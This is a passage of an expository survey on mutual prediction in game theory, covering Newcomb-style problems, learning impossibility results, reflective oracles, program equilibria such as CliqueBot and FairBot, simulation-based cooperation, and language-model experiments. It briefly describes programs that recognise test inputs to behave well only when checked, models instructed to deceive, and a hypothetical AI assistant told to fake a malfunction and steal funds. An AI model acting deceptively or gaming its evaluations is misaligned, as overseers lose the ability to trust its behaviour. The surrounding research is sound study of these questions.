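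The case is awkward for theories that recommend one-boxing, but not for causal decision theory, which recommends taking both boxes anyway. Evidential decision theorists lose their reason to one-box, because an agent that has already calculated the contents can't learn more about them from its choice. Functional decision theorists want the agent to ask what Omega would have forecast if the agent's decision procedure had a different output. But the agent has derived the forecast as a mathematical fact, and it is unclear how the agent should suppose that fact to be false.

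Updateless decision theory doesn't avoid the problem. An updateless agent gets the million even when both boxes are transparent, because it chooses its policy before it looks. But in this version the agent calculates the forecast instead of observing it, and a policy chosen in light of everything the agent can calculate already takes the forecast into account.

A defender of one-boxing could reply that running a program that contains a description of the agent doesn't force the agent's choice. The agent could work out the forecast and still take one box. That's true, and the agent would do well if Omega foresaw this choice. But it is difficult to state a decision theory that recommends it. One approach is to have the agent adopt a policy of one-boxing before it works out the forecast.

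The agent then has to decide how early to commit. It must think long enough to understand its situation and how Omega forecasts, but not so long that it discovers the forecast. If it commits too soon, it might promise to leave the thousand behind even if Omega's forecast is only a coin toss. Proponents of these theories have no agreed rule for when to stop thinking.

### Players who learn from experience

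Most people can't read each other's code, but they can learn by watching what others do. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) proved that in some simple games, rational players never learn to predict each other, even if they meet again and again.

Their example is matching pennies, played once a day. If the stake is a dollar, there is no difficulty. The game has one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose heads half the time, and each can work out the other's probabilities. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with prizes that each player values privately:

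| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| A plays tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

A still wants to match and B still wants to differ, but neither knows how much the other likes the prizes or minds paying for them. In equilibrium, each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between their options. Those probabilities therefore depend on the other's tastes, so neither player can calculate their own.

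Suppose for now that the players care only about the current day. B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and tails is next. A forecasts and plays tails. If B is a good forecaster, she foresees this and plays heads, so A's forecast is wrong. As in the one-day game, two definite choices can't both be best responses to accurate forecasts. At least one player must be randomising, and the other must have roughly the right probabilities.

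A player who maximises exactly will randomise only if both options are equally good. Suppose B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.127. If u is the value she puts on each outcome, she is indifferent only if

0.127 × u(buying a cone) + 0.873 × u(eating chips) = 0.127 × u(drinking a coke) + 0.873 × u(buying a shake).

Her tastes need not satisfy this equation. If she values a coke at 1, chips at 1.2 and having to buy anything at −1, she is indifferent only when the probability that A plays heads is exactly 11/21, or about 52.4 percent. At 52.3 percent she is certain to play heads, and at 52.5 percent, tails.

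If chance sets her tastes before the game begins, the probability that any of her forecasts ever makes her exactly indifferent is zero. She bases her forecasts on her starting beliefs and the days played so far. After ten days, for example, there are only finitely many possible records, so she can make only finitely many different forecasts, while her tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range. The same is true of A. So neither player ever randomises, and every day at least one of them makes a bad forecast.

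Jordan had used this argument in 1993 for players who care only about the present. Foster and Young extended it to players who also care about the future. Such players might accept a worse result today to learn something or to influence the opponent, which gives them many more possible strategies.

The theorem covers two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Each payoff includes a small random disturbance, fixed before play begins and known only to the player who receives that payoff. The players exactly maximise their expected payoffs given their forecasts, and they may use any learning rule that relies only on the actions they have seen. If the disturbances are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other's behaviour.

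Under Foster and Young's definition, a player learns to predict if the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the opponent's actual probabilities shrinks to zero. The player doesn't have to foresee the outcome of an opponent's random choice, and can still make occasional bad forecasts, provided they become rare.

The proof for patient players has four main steps:

1. If both players learned to predict, there would eventually be a long stretch of days on which both were very likely to make accurate forecasts.
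2. Either player can expect to roughly break even by tossing a fair coin every day. Their winnings add up to almost nothing, so with accurate forecasts neither can expect to win much more than that.
3. If one player were nearly certain to choose a particular side on one of these days, the other would foresee it, win that day, and toss coins from then on. That would yield more than step 2 allows, so both must randomise throughout the stretch.
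4. Randomising requires indifference. When the stretch is long enough, indifference throughout it is possible only for a set of payoffs that has probability zero.

Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium. For other finite games, Foster and Young derive a weaker result with normally distributed disturbances, where the failure has positive probability but may not be certain.

The theorem relies heavily on exact maximisation. B switches completely from heads to tails when her forecast moves by a fraction of a percent, much like Scriven's voters, whose support jumped when the predicted winner changed. Real people are unlikely to be so sensitive. If a player randomised whenever two options were nearly equally good, step 4 would fail. The theorem is therefore better evidence that perfect rationality conflicts with prediction than that ordinary people predict each other badly.

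An outsider may also succeed where the players fail. Foster and Young give the example of fictitious play, in which each player assumes that the opponent will choose heads as often as in the past and plays the best response. In games like matching pennies, the overall frequencies approach the equilibrium ones, so an onlooker who kept a tally could forecast them well. An onlooker who also knew both players' preferences and learning rules could forecast every move, since neither player is randomising. Like the usual Omega, this onlooker would make forecasts that neither player sees or reacts to.

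### A grain of truth

Foster and Young's result seems to conflict with an earlier, more hopeful one. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with beliefs about their opponents' strategies and revise those beliefs by the rules of probability. In 1993 they proved that these players learn, with probability one, to predict each other's play if each gives positive probability to the strategy the opponent is actually using, a condition called a "grain of truth". If the players also maximise their expected payoffs, their behaviour comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

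The grain of truth can be tiny. Suppose A follows a fixed pattern, but B gives that pattern only a one-in-a-million chance and otherwise believes that A tosses a fair coin every day. Each day that fits the pattern doubles the odds in its favour, because that day's choice is certain under the pattern but only 50 percent likely under the coin. After 20 days the odds are about even, and after 30 days B is almost sure that A is following the pattern.

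But a belief that looks open-minded may still lack the grain of truth. In an example from Foster and Young, each player thinks the other tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and allows for every possible bias. The best response to such an opponent is almost always to play one side with certainty, with the choice of heads or tails depending on the record so far. So neither player is tossing a coin with a fixed bias, and each has given zero probability to what the other is doing.

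Nachbar argued that this is a general problem. He supposed that each player regards some strategies as conventional, for example all those that a computer program of limited size could carry out. Ideally, each player's beliefs would be broad enough that they could learn to predict any conventional strategy, and each player would have a best response that is conventional, so that the opponent could learn to predict it too. Nachbar proved that in many games, including matching pennies, the two conditions can't both hold for both players if the conventional strategies don't favour particular players or actions and satisfy some other reasonable requirements.

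In matching pennies, suppose A picks a conventional strategy that doesn't randomise. If B plays the best response, A loses every day, when he could have broken even by tossing a coin. So A would pick this strategy only if he was so convinced that B would not respond this way that he would never learn otherwise. But B's response, which is to predict A's move and play the opposite side, is only a trivial variation on A's strategy. If his strategy counts as conventional, hers should as well. A can't learn to predict hers, though he was supposed to be able to learn to predict every conventional strategy.

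A player needs a fairly complicated strategy to take advantage of accurate forecasts of simple opponents. If both players have such strategies, neither is a simple opponent. Nachbar argued that caution alone does not guarantee success, and that players may need to be close to equilibrium before they start to learn. He did not claim that learning must fail, or even that it probably will.

### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

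All of these arguments assume that the players settle on definite choices, or that they can randomise only when an unlikely coincidence makes them indifferent. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano instead imagined, in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), programs that can consult an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions no ordinary program could. The questions can be about any program, including programs that consult the same oracle.

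A program asks the oracle whether some program will output 1 with a probability greater than p. If the probability is greater than p, the oracle must answer yes. If it is less than p, the oracle must answer no. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (The full definition also covers programs that might never finish.)

Consider a program that tries to defeat the oracle. It asks, "Will I output 1 with a probability greater than one half?" If the answer is yes it outputs 0, and if the answer is no it outputs 1. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. There are three cases:

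- If 1 − r is greater than one half, the oracle must answer yes. Then r is 1 and the program never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − r is less than one half, the oracle must answer no. Then r is 0 and the program always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − r is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random. It answers yes half the time, and the program outputs 1 half the time, as required.

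The diagonal argument therefore no longer leads to a contradiction. The oracle doesn't predict what the program will do on a particular occasion, and its answer is no better than a coin toss, but the probability is still correct. If the program had asked about a threshold of 70 percent, the oracle would have answered yes 30 percent of the time, and the program would have output 1 70 percent of the time.

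Two players can use the same oracle in matching pennies with dollar stakes. A asks whether B will play heads with a probability greater than one half, and plays heads if the answer is yes. B asks the same about A, and plays tails if the answer is yes. If B were more likely to play heads, A would certainly play heads, so B would certainly play tails. If B were more likely to play tails, A would play tails and B would play heads. The only consistent possibility is for both to play heads exactly half the time. The players avoid an endless loop because neither has to finish a simulation of the other.

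Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. They also showed that players who follow causal decision theory and consult the oracle will play a Nash equilibrium. The oracle supplies the randomness, which explains how indifferent players come to randomise with the equilibrium probabilities. In ordinary game theory, as Moriarty's case showed, an indifferent player has no reason to choose those probabilities over others.

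No ordinary computer can implement a reflective oracle. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that a program can keep revising its answers so that they converge on those of a reflective oracle. There is no general way to tell how close the answers are at any given time, so two real opponents with a deadline couldn't rely on such a program.

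Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used these oracles to construct a class of strategies that includes every strategy an ordinary program can carry out. The class also includes the best responses of players whose beliefs cover the whole class, so each player can give the other's actual strategy positive probability. This is the grain of truth that Nachbar thought was hard to secure. His argument appears not to apply because he required every conventional strategy that randomises to have some deterministic version that is also conventional, such as one that always plays heads in a tie. A program that consults the oracle can't reliably carry out such a version, because the oracle's answers don't reveal whether two options are exactly tied.

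Foster and Young's theorem still holds, because it concerns almost all payoffs drawn from a continuous range. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, too few to have one for every possible set of payoffs. A player whose beliefs cover every program will therefore still give zero probability to almost all the opponents that Foster and Young consider. The positive result applies to opponents whose payoffs a program can represent.

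A grain of truth about the opponent isn't always enough to act well. A player who doesn't know the rules of the game may wrongly expect an experiment to be disastrous, and so never try it and never find out. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that players can avoid this problem by picking one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acting on it for a while, and then picking again. Players who learn this way come close to a Nash equilibrium even in an unknown game, as long as a program can describe the game. In 2025, Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor showed that players with these beliefs converge in Kalai and Lehrer's sense when they know the game and play it repeatedly.

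## Programs that read or simulate each other and still reach an answer

No program correctly predicts every other program, but two players who would both gain from cooperating have no reason to submit programs designed to make predictions fail. They can write programs that are easy to predict, so each program has to predict only opponents of a similar kind. Since 2004, game theorists and computer scientists have found several ways to write such programs, some of which would run on an ordinary computer.

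### A program that recognises its own text

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then chooses an action for its player. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game of submitting programs, so neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

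Suppose the programs play a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A program called CliqueBot compares its opponent's text with its own. It cooperates if the two match character for character, and defects otherwise. If both owners submit CliqueBot, both get 3. If B's owner switches to any other program, A's CliqueBot defects, so B gets at most 1. Neither owner can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium.

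In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player can change their move without affecting the other player's, but here changing one program also changes what the other does. Even a causal decision theorist would submit CliqueBot against CliqueBot, because submitting it causes the opponent to cooperate.

CliqueBot avoids an endless regress because it doesn't try to predict what the opponent will do, but this also makes it fragile. Suppose another programmer writes the same program with an extra comma in a comment, which the computer ignores. Each program finds that the texts differ, so both defect and get 1. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give this fragility as a reason to look for other designs.

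Tennenholtz also used text comparison to show that many other outcomes can be stable. He proved that a program equilibrium can produce any average payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least their minimax payoff. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In this game it is 1, since a player who defects always gets at least that.

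For example, A's program might always cooperate while B's cooperates half the time, which gives A an average payoff of 1.5 and B an average of 4. If each program defects whenever the other's text isn't the expected one, neither owner can gain by changing only their own program, even though A's owner would prefer a fairer arrangement.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein and three co-authors described FairBot, a program that bases its move on what its opponent will do. FairBot searches for a proof, in a formal system of arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if a proof exists and defects if none does. Arithmetic allows such proofs because numbers can encode programs and proofs.

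FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since it is easy to prove that the program will cooperate. If the formal system proves only true statements, it cannot prove that a program that always defects will cooperate, so FairBot defects against that program. For the same reason, no opponent can defect against FairBot when FairBot cooperates.

It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet. A cooperates only if it can prove that B will, and B cooperates only if it can prove that A will. A proof about B would seem to need a proof about A inside it, which would need another proof about B, and so on. One might therefore expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

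*If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.*

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, give the formula, in which □ means "it is provable that":

□(□P → P) → □P

For two FairBots, let P be the statement "A and B both cooperate". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. Then it is provable that A cooperates, and also that B cooperates.
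2. A cooperates if there is a proof that B does, and B cooperates if there is a proof that A does. So both cooperate, and P is true.
3. The formal system can follow this reasoning itself, because it can refer to both programs' code. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
5. Each program's search therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

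The two programs do not need to have the same text, because the argument uses only what each program does when it finds a proof.

Löb's theorem can look like a trick because it seems to turn an "if" into a fact. Its proof uses a self-referential sentence S, which means "if S is provable, then P is true". If S is provable, the system can also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof, and from these two results it can prove P. The theorem assumes that if P is provable, P is true, so if S is provable, P is true. This is what S means, so the system has proved S, and P follows.

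The agent that defeats every predictor also refers to a forecast of its own action, but it acts to make that forecast false. Mutual prediction works here because both players, like FairBot, respond to a forecast that they will cooperate by cooperating.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot can't be run as described, because if there is no proof that the opponent cooperates, it would have to check infinitely many possible proofs before it could defect. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which allows a program to check only proofs of up to k symbols and defect if it finds none, so the search always ends. Two such programs still cooperate if k is large enough. The proof has to mention k, but even a huge number can be written in few symbols, so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough.

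Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell later called this program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They also described CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other. The argument that two DupocBots cooperate still works if you swap "cooperate" and "defect" throughout, so each CupodBot finds a proof that the other will defect.

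Critch and his co-authors left open what happens when a DupocBot meets a CupodBot with the same limit. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled this for a particular formal system in which the two actions play symmetrical roles. Exchanging the actions turns any proof that CupodBot cooperates into an equally long proof that DupocBot defects, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate even though there was a proof that it defects, which is impossible in a system that proves only truths. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects and gets 5 with the payoffs above, while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing.

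DupocBot can also fail to prove a fact that looks obvious from outside. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. This program cooperates with DupocBot, but to prove that, DupocBot must prove that the program's search fails, and a proof that no short proof exists may itself be long. Duclaux and colleagues could not determine whether the proof fits within DupocBot's length limit. They showed that a proof within the limit would settle an open question about how briefly a formal system can prove that it contains no short contradiction.

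Even a limited search for proofs is impractical. With 50 possible symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 symbols, and useful proofs are much longer. Duclaux and colleagues therefore proved theorems about what the programs would do, and checked them with software, instead of running the searches. Cooper and colleagues point out that a large neural network would cause a further problem, because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output.

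### Simulating the opponent and sometimes stopping

A program can learn about an opponent it doesn't understand by running it. The obvious design simulates the opponent's response and copies it, but two such programs would run each other forever. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld solved this with a small random chance of stopping. His program works as follows:

1. With a small probability e, cooperate at once.
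2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent playing against this program, and do whatever the simulated opponent does.

When two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run has probability e of ending the chain, so the chain contains 1/e runs on average, counting the original program, or 100 runs if e is 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it ran, so both programs always cooperate, however long the chain is.

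If the opponent always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability e and otherwise copies the defection. The defector earns

5e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 4e.

If e is below one half, this is less than the 3 the defector would get from mutual cooperation. With e at 0.01, the defector earns 1.04.

An opponent that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. Suppose it defects a small fraction d of the time, gaining 2 each time it defects against a cooperating program. Oesterheld's program simulates it with probability 1 − e, and so defects (1 − e)d of the time, and the opponent loses 3 each time. Occasional defection doesn't benefit the opponent if 3(1 − e) is at least 2, that is, if e is at most one third. At e = 0.4, however, an opponent that defects one time in ten earns 3.014 on average. If e is one third or less, no opponent can earn more than 3, so two copies of Oesterheld's program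 are in equilibrium.

This program is much more robust than CliqueBot, since it treats any two opponents that behave alike in the same way. Its simulation uses fresh randomness, like the version of Omega that runs one copy of the agent. Against an opponent that randomises, it therefore copies one sample of the opponent's behaviour and doesn't need to predict a particular random choice.

### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

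One simulation may not be enough to deter cheating. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player. If she sends it, the money doubles to $6, and the second player can return $4 or keep everything. Suppose she simulates him once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4. If he keeps everything a quarter of the time, he passes this test three quarters of the time and then gets $3 on average. He therefore earns $2.25 overall, more than the $2 he would get by always returning $4.

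If the first player runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, the greedy player passes only 9/16 of the time and earns about $1.69. He can't earn more than $2 at any other rate of greed, so being fair is his best response. Her simulations end because his program returns the money without simulating her.

When every player simulates the others, more simulations can prevent the programs from ever finishing. Suppose three players each use Oesterheld's program, and each simulates both of the others with probability 1 − e. If e is 0.1, each run starts 1.8 further runs on average, so the expected number grows at every level. Let h be the probability that a run ever ends. It ends if it stops at once, or if it starts two simulations and both end:

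h = e + (1 − e)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = e/(1 − e). When e is below one half, the smaller solution, e/(1 − e), is the actual probability that the programs halt. At e = 0.1 it is 1/9, so the programs will probably run forever. A smaller e deters cheating better between two players, but it makes halting even less likely here.

Each player could instead simulate one of the others at random. This works in some three-player dilemmas, but not when a player needs to know who defected first. Suppose two players can each either benefit everyone or take a larger private gain, and a third can fine one of them and give the money to the other. If the third player simulates one of the two and sees a defection, the simulated player might only be punishing an earlier defection by the other.

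Cooper and colleagues ensure that the programs halt by having each one set in advance how deep its simulations will go. The program reads a list of random numbers until it reaches one smaller than a fixed threshold e. The number of entries before that one is its depth. At depth zero it acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, with the start of the list removed. Each simulated program therefore has a smaller depth, until the depth reaches zero and the process ends, which happens with probability one. The number of runs can still grow so fast that the average running time is infinite, unless the programs store and reuse earlier results.

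If all the programs read the same random list, they can observe a whole imagined history of play and identify who defected first. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can then sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their random choices, as long as each player gets more than their minimax payoff.

Without shared randomness, these programs can sustain fewer outcomes, as a game between three pirates shows. If all three cooperate, they get 10 gold pieces each. If one defects while the others cooperate, he gets 14 and they get nothing. Any pirate can hire a lawyer, but enforcing a split of 9 each takes two lawyers, and a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

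Suppose one pirate defects three quarters of the time, using a random number that stays the same in every simulation another pirate runs. Each of the other two then sees a defection with probability at most 3/4. Because they use separate random lists, the probability that both see a defection and hire lawyers is at most 9/16. The first pirate averages 10.75 pieces, so he gains by deviating. If the others punish him by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, he still averages about 10.66.

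Cooper and colleagues prove that no better design fixes this if the programs use their opponents' code only by running it, have no shared randomness, and can't punish an opponent by running forever. Programs that compare texts can sustain cooperation among the pirates because they always detect a change of program. But if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action, as in the game with fines, simulation can sustain all payoffs above the minimax level without shared randomness.

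### Simulating the game as a whole

Programs can also share one simulation instead of each running its own. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a device that simulates both players' interaction and shows it to them before they act. A single simulation isn't enough to make them cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because players who have watched it know that they are real and that nobody will see their choice before acting. They therefore defect whatever the simulation showed.

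Kovarik and colleagues therefore also give a device to the simulated players, to the players in their simulation, and so on. Each time, the device has some probability p, such as 1 percent, of not running a simulation, so the nesting eventually ends. The innermost players act without seeing anything. The players one level up see what the innermost players did, and the real players see the results from every level below them. Only the real players' actions determine the payoffs.

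The setup is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with the innermost simulation as the first round. Let u₀ be a player's payoff from the actions chosen after no simulations, u₁ the payoff from those chosen after one, and so on. The probability that the real players see exactly n simulations is p(1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected payoff is

p[u₀ + (1 − p)u₁ + (1 − p)²u₂ + …].

This is the formula for an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts for 1 − p times as much as the one before. Results about repeated games, including folk theorems, therefore apply.

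For example, both players might cooperate until they see the other defect at any level, and defect from then on. A player who has seen only cooperation, through any number of simulations, has probability p of being real. If she defects, she gets 5 if she is real, and otherwise causes mutual defection at every level above her, which gives 1. Her expected payoff is 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, the same as an unconditional defector gets against Oesterheld's program. At p = 1 percent this is 1.04, while continued cooperation gives her 3.

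The players must be unable to tell whether they are real or simulated. Otherwise, the real ones would defect without fear of punishment, and the simulated cooperation would be a poor guide to what the real players do. The players must also care only about the real payoffs, like the copy in Newcomb's problem that cares about the original's money. Kovarik and colleagues accept that making a simulation indistinguishable from reality can be difficult. Their result concerns AI agents whose code someone can run in a controlled environment, and would be hard to apply to people.

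The same threat can enforce unfair terms. One player might demand that it defect and the other cooperate whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect permanently if the other refuses. With the payoffs above and p at 1 percent, the exploited player averages about 2.7 and the other about 3.2. The exploited player still does much better by accepting than under permanent mutual defection.

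### More than one stable outcome

When two players predict each other, accuracy alone doesn't determine what they should expect. Two programs that always defect are perfectly predictable, and neither owner can gain by replacing their own program, so mutual defection remains a program equilibrium.

Duclaux and colleagues compared eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. They found three groups of equilibria. The programs always cooperate in the first group and always defect in the second. The third is a single equilibrium in which the players choose programs at random and both cooperate 11 times in 18. Every fully cooperative equilibrium uses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

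They also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Some outcomes depend on the unsolved question about proof lengths. Under one assumption about those cases, every starting mixture they tried ended in full cooperation, and under the opposite assumption 95.9 percent did. This suggests that cooperation can have an advantage when programs read each other, but the result comes from eight chosen programs, and an owner who could write any program might find others that do better.

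Transparency matters only if it reveals the differences between programs that affect the outcome. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent observes, program equilibria in which the players don't randomise have the same outcomes as the original game's equilibria, so they can't sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, an opponent might test a program on a set of sample inputs. If the program can recognise those inputs, it can cooperate on them and defect in the real game.

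Omega is a better model of mutual prediction for some agents than for others. Agents can predict each other reliably if they are built to be predictable and each can inspect what matters about the other. But opponents who want to surprise each other still face the problem of Holmes and Moriarty, even if each can read all of the other's code.

### Language models that read and write strategies

Language models can read code without proving anything about it or running it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted 87.6 percent correctly. It still got 84.2 percent right after the experimenters removed comments and replaced names in the code with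 meaningless strings, so it wasn't relying mainly on labels such as "tit for tat".

Models that didn't reason by default did much better when told to work step by step. Mistral Small, for instance, improved from 40.2 to 79.7 percent on the original code. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But the task is much easier than mutual prediction, because the opponent always cooperates and doesn't try to predict anyone.

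In a second experiment, models wrote programs that received their opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the model Kimi K2 for both players and told each player to maximise its payoff, to do so without deception, or to use deception where it helped. They did ten separate runs of ten stages each. At each stage the programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, or a game of collecting coins on a grid. Before writing a new program, each model could read the opponent's previous one.

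The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models moved towards simple strategies that responded to the opponent's past moves. But they kept adapting to each other between stages. Another model, acting as judge, classified only 9.9 percent of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which types would spread in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest players was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, players told only to maximise their payoff took over. Repeated play can support cooperation even when nobody sees any code, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the cooperation came from reading code.

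Lin and colleagues had language models write a program in response to an opponent's code, then repeatedly improve it using the results of play and tests of whether it ran correctly. They report success on several simple coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid. Players in such games have less reason to betray each other than in a prisoner's dilemma.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) wrote nine strategies in ordinary prose instead of code. In each encounter, one player chose whether to split 60 units equally or keep them all. A language model read both strategies and judged which choice that player's strategy required. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 81 ordered pairs, including each strategy against itself. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same verdict on 79 of the pairs, and Claude Fable 5 on 78.

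The highest-scoring strategy, Mirror, shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When Mirror meets itself, this rule allows both players to share or both to refuse. FairBot's rule sounds similar, but Löb's theorem determines what two FairBots do. For two Mirrors, the models chose sharing. Glass attributes this choice to the judge's disposition, so a different judge might have made them refuse each other.

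Always sharing and always refusing were the two lowest-scoring strategies. Glass also modelled how the popularity of each strategy would change if successful ones spread, and found two stable mixtures when selection was strong. In one, a strategy that refuses to share with indiscriminate sharers drives them out. In the other, indiscriminate sharers survive alongside a strategy called Chivalry, which treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Of 2,000 random starting mixtures, 79.6 percent led to the first and 20.4 percent to the second. The starting proportions of the two rival strategies were enough to predict the result in 91 percent of cases.

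## Predictors that pay for their knowledge and have aims of their own

The programs described so far could mostly read or run each other without giving anything up. Omega also gives nothing up to make its forecasts, and it wants nothing from the outcome. People who check up on each other usually have to spend time or money on it, and they do it because they have something to lose. A predictor in their position has to decide whether a forecast is worth the time or money, and the agent being predicted can try to guess that decision.

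### A trust game with a price on prediction

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do. In the main example, Alice is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant does its job, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and siphon off all $150,000.

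Bobble shares some of the assistant's code to win Alice's trust. She can now pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and see what it does. If she does this, she trusts the assistant only if it cooperates in the simulation. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
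| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks away in every equilibrium, because Bobble would betray her if she trusted it. With the last row, the two can do business in equilibrium, but only if both randomise. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would skip the simulation, since it would lower her payoff by 7 and tell her nothing new. But if she always trusted Bobble without simulating, it would betray her.

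Let x be the probability that Bobble betrays. Alice's expected payoffs are:

- Trusting blindly: 25(1 − x) − 100x = 25 − 125x
- Simulating: 25(1 − x) − 7 = 18 − 25x

These are equal when 100x = 7, so Bobble betrays 7 percent of the time. A simulation saves Alice 100 whenever Bobble would have betrayed her, so at this rate it saves her 7 on average, which equals its cost. Either option gives her an average of 25 − 8.75 = 16.25.

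Let s be the probability that Alice simulates. Bobble gets 25 from cooperating whether or not she simulates. Betrayal yields 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, or 150(1 − s) on average. The two payoffs are equal when 1 − s is 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and Bobble's expected gain is 25.

Alice gets 16.25, which is 8.75 less than she would get from an honest partner she never checked. Simulating costs her about 5.83 of that on average. She loses another 1.46 in missed profits when she catches Bobble and walks away, and the last 1.46 to successful betrayals, which happen about once in 86 games.

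In a second kind of equilibrium, Alice walks away without simulating, Bobble mostly plans to betray her, and both get nothing. Simulating would lower Alice's payoff by 7 and add 25 whenever Bobble turned out to be honest, so she gains nothing by it if Bobble cooperates at most 28 percent of the time. Bobble can't improve its own payoff by becoming honest, because Alice would still walk away without simulating. The option to simulate therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

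Kovařík and colleagues note that one can view Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker as versions of this game in which the predictor's behaviour is fixed. If Alice could bind herself to simulate every time, as Omega does, Bobble would always cooperate and she would get 18, more than 16.25. She can't get this in equilibrium because Bobble knows she would like to skip the simulation and save the 7. Causal and evidential decision theorists agree here, since Bobble instructs the assistant before Alice looks, and the instructions cause what she sees.

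### What a lower price does

If the price of simulating falls from 7 to 1, Alice still simulates with probability 5/6, because her rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between honesty and betrayal, and Bobble doesn't pay for the simulation. Bobble becomes more honest, betraying her 1 percent of the time, and Alice's expected gain rises to 23.75. She would simulate more often if betrayal paid Bobble more, for example nine times in ten if it paid 250 instead of 150. At a price of 20, Alice's expected gain falls to zero, and above that the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

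Kovařík and colleagues prove that other games behave similarly. As the price changes, the simulator's strategy stays the same and the other player's changes in proportion, except at a finite number of prices where the equilibrium changes abruptly.

They also show that simulation can help both players when lack of trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could openly commit to an action in advance. Barring certain ties between payoffs, every such game has an equilibrium with simulation that both players prefer to all the equilibria without it, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

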